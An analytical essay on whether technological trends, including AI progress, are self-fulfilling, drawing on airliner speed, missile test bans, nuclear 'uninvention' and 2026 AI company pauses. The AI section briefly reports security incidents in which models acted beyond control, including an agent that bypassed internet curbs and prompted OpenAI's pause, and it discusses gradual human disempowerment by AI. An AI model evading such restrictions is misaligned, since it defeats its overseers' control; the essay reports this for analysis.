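Competition can sustain a trend even if nobody believes in it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe asked how much technological determinism can explain. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), he answered that economic and military competition constrain the overall outcome, although each actor can for a time make uncompetitive choices.

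Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that adopt every new technology and grow by 20 per cent a year, and the other half comes from cautious firms that grow by 5 per cent. After ten years, the cautious firms produce 21 per cent of the output, and after twenty years they produce about 6 per cent. Over those twenty years, the industry's growth rate rises from 12.5 to 19 per cent a year, even though no firm changes its policy.

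This mechanism comes closest to justifying determinism, because it needs no forecast or conspiracy and works even against people who sincerely refuse to take part. But it applies only where a firm that refuses loses customers or a state that refuses loses security. Airlines lost little by navigating less accurately than missiles did. Patrons can also protect an uncompetitive choice, as the military probably did for American toolmakers.

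Fear of being driven out by competitors can change what firms do before competition drives any of them out. If managers mechanise because they expect their rivals to, there may soon be no unmechanised firms left whose results could show whether the fear was justified. Researchers who want to know whether competition or belief sustains a trend should therefore look for firms that refused to follow it and find out how they fared.

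### The claim that AI's course is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives ensure that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anybody decides.

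Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention, which Ogburn and Thomas had pointed out a century earlier. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Isolated societies also found similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities laid out in grids. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

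These cases are good evidence that people soon find an invention once they have the means to make it, but much weaker evidence about when the means will arrive. The computing power for GPT-4 existed in 2020 because firms and governments had paid for better chips for decades. Saying that people can "only" delay a trend concedes a lot when they measure the trend by its annual rate, because a delay lowers that rate.

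Barnett and colleagues also address two apparent counterexamples. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal and gas could replace it. Human cloning has not gone ahead, but it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it quickly offers an overwhelming economic or military advantage. This claim is more plausible than the one in their title because it makes inevitability depend on the rewards.

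They then argue that any nation that refuses AI will fall far behind. Even if that is true, it doesn't show which game nations are playing, because a player that restrains alone gets 0 in both games. To show that restraint is impossible without enforcement, they would have to show that a nation does better by continuing alone than by joining in mutual restraint. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, enforcement remains an option, though they dismiss it by pointing to past bans that failed.

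Their essay also argues that full automation is desirable because it would bring great wealth and medical cures, and it ends with an advertisement for engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable". If everyone gained more by continuing together than by restraining together, there would be no dilemma and no need to claim that the outcome was inevitable. The claim matters mainly to readers who would prefer restraint. If they are in a trust dilemma, an essay that lowers their trust in others from 70 to 60 per cent would be enough to make them continue.

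In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Kulveit objected that the essay leaves out the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting together. *Technocalvinism*, a Cosmos Institute essay by Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago, makes the related argument that people have steered technology before and must believe they can in order to do so again. Belief alone would be enough only in a trust dilemma. But Drago also wants developers to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a powerful technology that keeps a place for people. By the Mechanize founders' own reasoning about nuclear power, a good substitute would make full automation easier to restrict.

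### How talk of a race can help create one

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story that America is racing China to artificial general intelligence is a "dangerous fiction". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, he thinks the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a series of essays published at Cambridge.

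In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that China was not racing towards AGI. They said its government wanted to spread AI through the economy, and they saw no sign of a national project like the Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and that its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it only cautiously. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals.

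If this is right, the race story closely fits Merton's original definition, because it is a false belief that could make itself true. American leaders who expect China to race would speed up, and Chinese leaders would then see a reason to do the same. Some evidence suggests that talk of a race has weakened supporters of restraint. The United States' 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life much harder for people in China arguing for safety rules. But one remark is not evidence that Beijing changed its policy.

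Correcting the story could be enough to prevent the race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where an American government certain of Chinese restraint would still gain by continuing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also raise a difficulty for their own side by saying that the real race is between American companies, since those companies would still compete for customers and investors if nobody mentioned China.

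However, American companies share a government that could enforce restraint on all of them, and people use the story about China to argue against such enforcement. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Talk of a race can therefore undermine both trust between countries and enforcement within a country. These effects depend little on whether the speakers are sincere, and Transformer describes both people who believe in the race and companies that want contracts or looser rules.

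### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies without a sudden AI takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human work. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, companies and governments will want to use it, and those that refuse will fall behind. Each decision may make sense on its own, but together they leave people with less and less influence.

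One part of this argument describes a self-fulfilling prophecy that a change in expectations could stop. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to take over a task will stop training for it, and firms will stop paying for the training. Skilled workers then become scarce, which makes automation more necessary. A profession could have two stable states, one with many trainees and one with hardly any, and a credible promise of future jobs might keep it in the first.

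Most of the argument resembles a prisoner's dilemma reinforced by selection. A country that limits AI to preserve its citizens' influence may fall behind those that do not, so Kulveit and colleagues think limits will depend on international coordination. They also think that the more valuable the forbidden uses are, the harder companies will try to get around the rules.

They also point out that the enforcer can change, which the simple game leaves out. States that depend on taxes from workers have a reason to listen to them. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to, much as governments with large oil revenues can often ignore their citizens. Suppose a penalty of 2 has reduced the reward for continuing alone from 5 to 3. If the companies use their new wealth to lobby the penalty down to 0.5, that reward rises to 4.5, which is again more than the 4 from mutual restraint.

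In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this picture is too deterministic, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. Drawing on Merton, he expects people to respond, perhaps abruptly, to what they think AI will do. Widespread fear that AI is nearing a threshold might cause a social upheaval even if AI never reached it.

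A response curve can slope downwards to represent this. Suppose that fast expected progress provokes strikes, protests and new laws:

achieved rate = 60 − 0.5 × expected rate

The resting point in this industry is again 40 per cent, but an exaggerated forecast at first lowers the achieved rate. If developers persuade everyone to expect 80 per cent, opposition grows and the rate falls to 20. Once people expect only 20, opposition fades and the rate rises to 50. The swings then get smaller until the rate settles at 40.

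Jedlička is right that opposition could change the outcome, but somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They think people can still intervene, but worry that opposition will achieve less the longer people wait, as strikes stop hurting employers and governments stop needing their citizens' taxes.

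## What attempts to stop or slow a trend show

Some technological trends have stopped, and governments and companies have tried to interrupt others. The outcome in each case may have depended on lost confidence, cost, a physical limit or an enforced rule. Only lost confidence would support MacKenzie's claim that technological trajectories are self-fulfilling prophecies.

### Airliners stopped getting faster

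The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900. Another threefold gain in the same time would have taken airliners to about 2,700 kilometres an hour by 1980, and many people in aviation expected something close to that. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which would fly at twice the speed of sound. The US government soon began funding a larger and faster rival from Boeing, and airlines reserved delivery slots for both.

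The mistaken forecast that supersonic aircraft would take over passenger travel even affected the design of a slower aircraft, the Boeing 747. Boeing expected the 747 to lose its passengers to supersonic aircraft, so it put the cockpit above the main deck, creating the 747's hump, to let airlines load freight through the nose.

Congress cut off money for the American supersonic airliner in 1971. Early in 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land the same year. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it. Today's airliners cruise at roughly the speed of the Boeing 707.

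Supersonic airliners were possible, but physics made them expensive. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and its sonic boom made it unwelcome over land. The oil crisis can't explain why Congress and the two American airlines withdrew, because they did so before it began in October 1973. Belief in faster airliners seems to have faded because the expense and noise became clear, so this case is weak evidence that a loss of confidence can stop a trend by itself.

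The end of the trend toward faster airliners counts against the view that a lasting break needs a radical change in knowledge, because engineers knew more about supersonic flight in 1980 than in 1960. Competition did not keep the trend going, because an airline with slower planes could offer cheaper seats, which most passengers preferred.

### Limiting missile tests to reduce confidence

Airlines lost interest in speed without anyone planning it, whereas supporters of limits on missile flight tests deliberately sought to weaken confidence in the missiles. Governments considered such limits throughout most of the Cold War. *A Flight Test Ban as a Tool for Curbing Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Lumpe, 1997) sets out the case for them. A new American missile typically made 20 to 30 development flights under ideal conditions, then another 30 or 40 under more realistic ones so that planners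 could estimate its accuracy and reliability. After that, the Air Force fired about six a year to check for ageing and keep crews in practice.

Planners needed so many flights because a few successes prove little. If a missile succeeds in all of *n* tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that its reliability is at least:

0.05^(1/*n*)

At that level of confidence, six successes out of six establish a success rate of at least about 61 per cent, while thirty out of thirty establish a rate of at least about 90 per cent.

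This uncertainty is a bigger problem for an attacker than for a country that wants to retaliate. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, about 10 silos survive. If the chance is 50 per cent, about 250 survive, which is far too many for a safe first strike. But a country with 1,000 missiles that work half the time can still deliver about 500 of them in retaliation. Lumpe quotes Robert Sherman, a supporter of limits, who argued that stability would be greatest if only 30 to 70 per cent of each side's missiles were likely to work.

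Walter Slocombe replied that governments would worry about massive undetected faults, which would create pressure to use the missiles early or, more probably, to abandon the ban. Another sceptic, Farooq Hussain, pointed out that space engineers had learned to build very reliable rockets with few test flights by including back-up systems. Lumpe answered that back-ups add weight and cost, which are unacceptable in most military missiles.

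The record of new missiles supports her argument. Six of the eight strategic missiles that the superpowers first tested in the 1980s failed on their first flight. In the winter of 1965–66, a Soviet missile already in mass production exploded on its launch pad. The cause was an instability that appeared only at around −30 degrees Celsius, and engineers had tested the engine at −20 and −40 but not at −30.

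Her case is weaker for missiles already in service. She argues that a ban on flight tests would gradually make them less reliable, but she also says that the services detect deterioration mainly through inspections and ground tests, which the ban would still allow. The ban would probably have mainly affected new designs.

No government tried a complete ban on missile flight tests, so nobody knows how one would have affected confidence in the missiles. Several treaties, including SALT II and START, restricted some tests. The security scholar Janne Nolan wrote that none of the five declared nuclear powers had ever seriously considered banning them all. Lumpe attributes continued testing partly to the laboratories' need for work and the market that testing gave aerospace companies. The US Navy had set aside 138 Trident II missiles for test flights over the life of its submarines. Under a ban,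 countries would still have flown rockets to launch satellites. In March 1993 Russia test-launched an SS-25 missile converted into a satellite launcher.

### Whether engineers could forget how to build the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, although most people assume they can't be. If designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent some of what they knew. In the version in *Knowing Machines*, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they suggest that losing this knowledge might take a gap of two generations.

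Their argument depends on designers' tacit, or unwritten, knowledge. The physics of the atomic bomb was largely in place by 1943, and the scientists working on it expected the rest to be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. His laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000 within three years of its founding. Much of their work was practical, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

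MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if a test explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write down everything he knew in a secret textbook, but gave up.

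Countries that copied an existing bomb also had trouble. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to explode their own, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistani engineers spent several years learning to make the explosive part work.

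MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these delays are weaker evidence than they look. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which may have taken longer than designing the weapon. The American designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. However, colleagues who supported a ban also thought judgement mattered, as did computer specialists whom one might expect to favour explicit rules.

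Several other things would make reinvention easier than the original invention. Governments now know that the bomb works, so they would be less likely to give up after early failures. Engineers could learn some of the skills from nuclear power or from anti-tank weapons, which use similarly shaped explosives. A country or terrorist group that stole the nuclear material might also settle for a crude bomb. During the Cold War, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But most of the practical problems that delayed earlier programmes came after the design stage.

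The voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958 had already shown how confidence can change when testing stops. During the roughly three years it lasted, American designers went on working with computers, and some senior staff left. One person told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people began to believe the programs were "absolutely true". When testing resumed, a test showed that designers had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen in the warheads, affected older weapons, and doubts spread to much of the arsenal.

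The pause made designers more confident in their calculations, because no test could contradict them. Sherman expected almost the opposite from a ban on missile flights. A halt can therefore leave a belief intact or even strengthen it, at least until somebody checks it.

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions again in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories turned to simulations and smaller experiments, and began training scientists to look after weapons they could not test. The laboratories stopped building new designs, and even a change of glue in an old warhead could alarm their scientists. The halt ended one line of work, but the laboratories, their budgets and much of their expertise survived.

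Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament would require dismantling the whole system, including its materials, skills and institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. Otherwise, a cancelled technology can return, as the missile guidance system SABRE did in the MX after its laboratory survived the cancellation.

### What AI companies stopped in 2026

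Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before it had to defend that promise to investors. Its earlier safety policy committed it to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivals can therefore prevent a pause by keeping up with Anthropic.

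In July, AI employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which could put pressure on their employers but not bind them. The companies acted only after a series of security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

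Other work continued. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after another incident. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause covered all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The company set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its competitors kept going, and Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

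OpenAI and Anthropic paused because they could not control some of what their models did, not because of rising costs or doubts about scaling. That lack of control may even have persuaded investors that the models were powerful. Within days of OpenAI's broader pause, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors had not necessarily agreed to that valuation, but OpenAI evidently did not think the pause had ruined its prospects.

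### Promises to slow down together

Dario Amodei tried to get other companies to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one measure it could adopt alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, since Meta had delayed its own model when it needed to.

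Companies can agree that the industry should slow down and still not know what their rivals will do next month. None of the replies included a limit on training, so rivals had nothing to check. Statements of agreement could still help in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An auditor might make a later agreement easier to verify. The accord covers how companies supervise their own work, and Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

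The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the American announcement. Talks could reduce each government's fear that the other is racing, but this agreement did not require either country to train fewer or smaller models.

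| Step in 2026 | Who was bound | For how long | What continued | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Until 24 February | Model development | Its own policy, which it could rewrite |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | – | Company work | Nothing |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Other work and the release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
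| Anthropic's summer pause | Anthropic | Several weeks | Less risky training and new releases | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | No end date | Work outside the pause, and rivals' training | OpenAI |
| Promise to admit evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | No end date | Training | Public promises |
| White House accord | Six companies | Not a pause | Training | Nothing in law |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Not a pause | Development in both countries | Diplomacy |

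### Why a short pause proves little

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently risen by about 16 points a year. If all progress had stopped for two weeks, the loss would have been:

16 × 2 ÷ 52 = 0.6 points

Epoch AI's score for one older model, OpenAI's o1, differed by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables, so a 0.6-point loss would be hard to detect. Estimates of the trend are even less precise. Epoch AI has put recent growth at 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the period. Over a year, the difference between 14 and 16 points equals about six and a half weeks of progress.

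The real pauses were also much narrower than a complete stop. OpenAI and Anthropic could move staff and computers to other work, and chips they had already ordered kept arriving. A company whose computing power grows fivefold a year gains about 6 per cent in two weeks. A training run that starts two weeks late can therefore use slightly more computing power than planned and make up some of the lost time.

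The index rises only when a company releases a better model. A two-week delay would make one release appear slightly later on the chart, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay. OpenAI's September pause could in principle last long enough to matter, but the best score might still keep rising because of Anthropic or Google. A chart of the whole industry would then show how easily rivals can replace one company rather than how much OpenAI lost.

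The trend's survival through the summer of 2026 doesn't show that it is unstoppable or that the pauses were useless. The companies wanted time to improve their safeguards, and they could have achieved that without slowing the industry.

### What a real test would look like

A useful test would require every leading developer, in China as well as the United States, to slow the growth of its computing power for at least a year. If any company were left out of the agreement, customers and investors could move to it. Inspectors would have to count chips, check how much electricity data centres used, and look for rented computers and training spread over many small sites.

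If the cut halved progress on the index, from 16 to 8 points a year, the shortfall would be 4 points after six months and 8 after a year, far more than the difference between editions of Epoch AI's tables. Researchers would need to commit to the tests and scoring method beforehand so that nobody could redefine progress after seeing the results.

The result would show how much AI progress depends on computing power. On its own, it would be weak evidence about the effect of belief, because progress might slow for lack of chips. Researchers would also have to track what the agreement didn't limit, such as hiring and spending on better algorithms. If companies cut these too because they now expected slower progress, belief would have added to the effect of the limit. If they spent more on algorithms to make up for the missing chips, progress might slow less than the scaling laws predict.

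The effect on expectations could also take time to appear, because AI companies have signed contracts that run into the 2030s.

If companies knew the limit would end after a year, they would probably keep ordering chips for the following year and plan to catch up. If it had no end date, they would have to decide whether they still believed in the old rate of progress. The clearest evidence would come from comparing two groups of companies under the same limit, one expecting it to end soon and the other expecting it to last. Both groups would have the same computing power at first, so an early difference in their hiring or research spending would probably come from their expectations.
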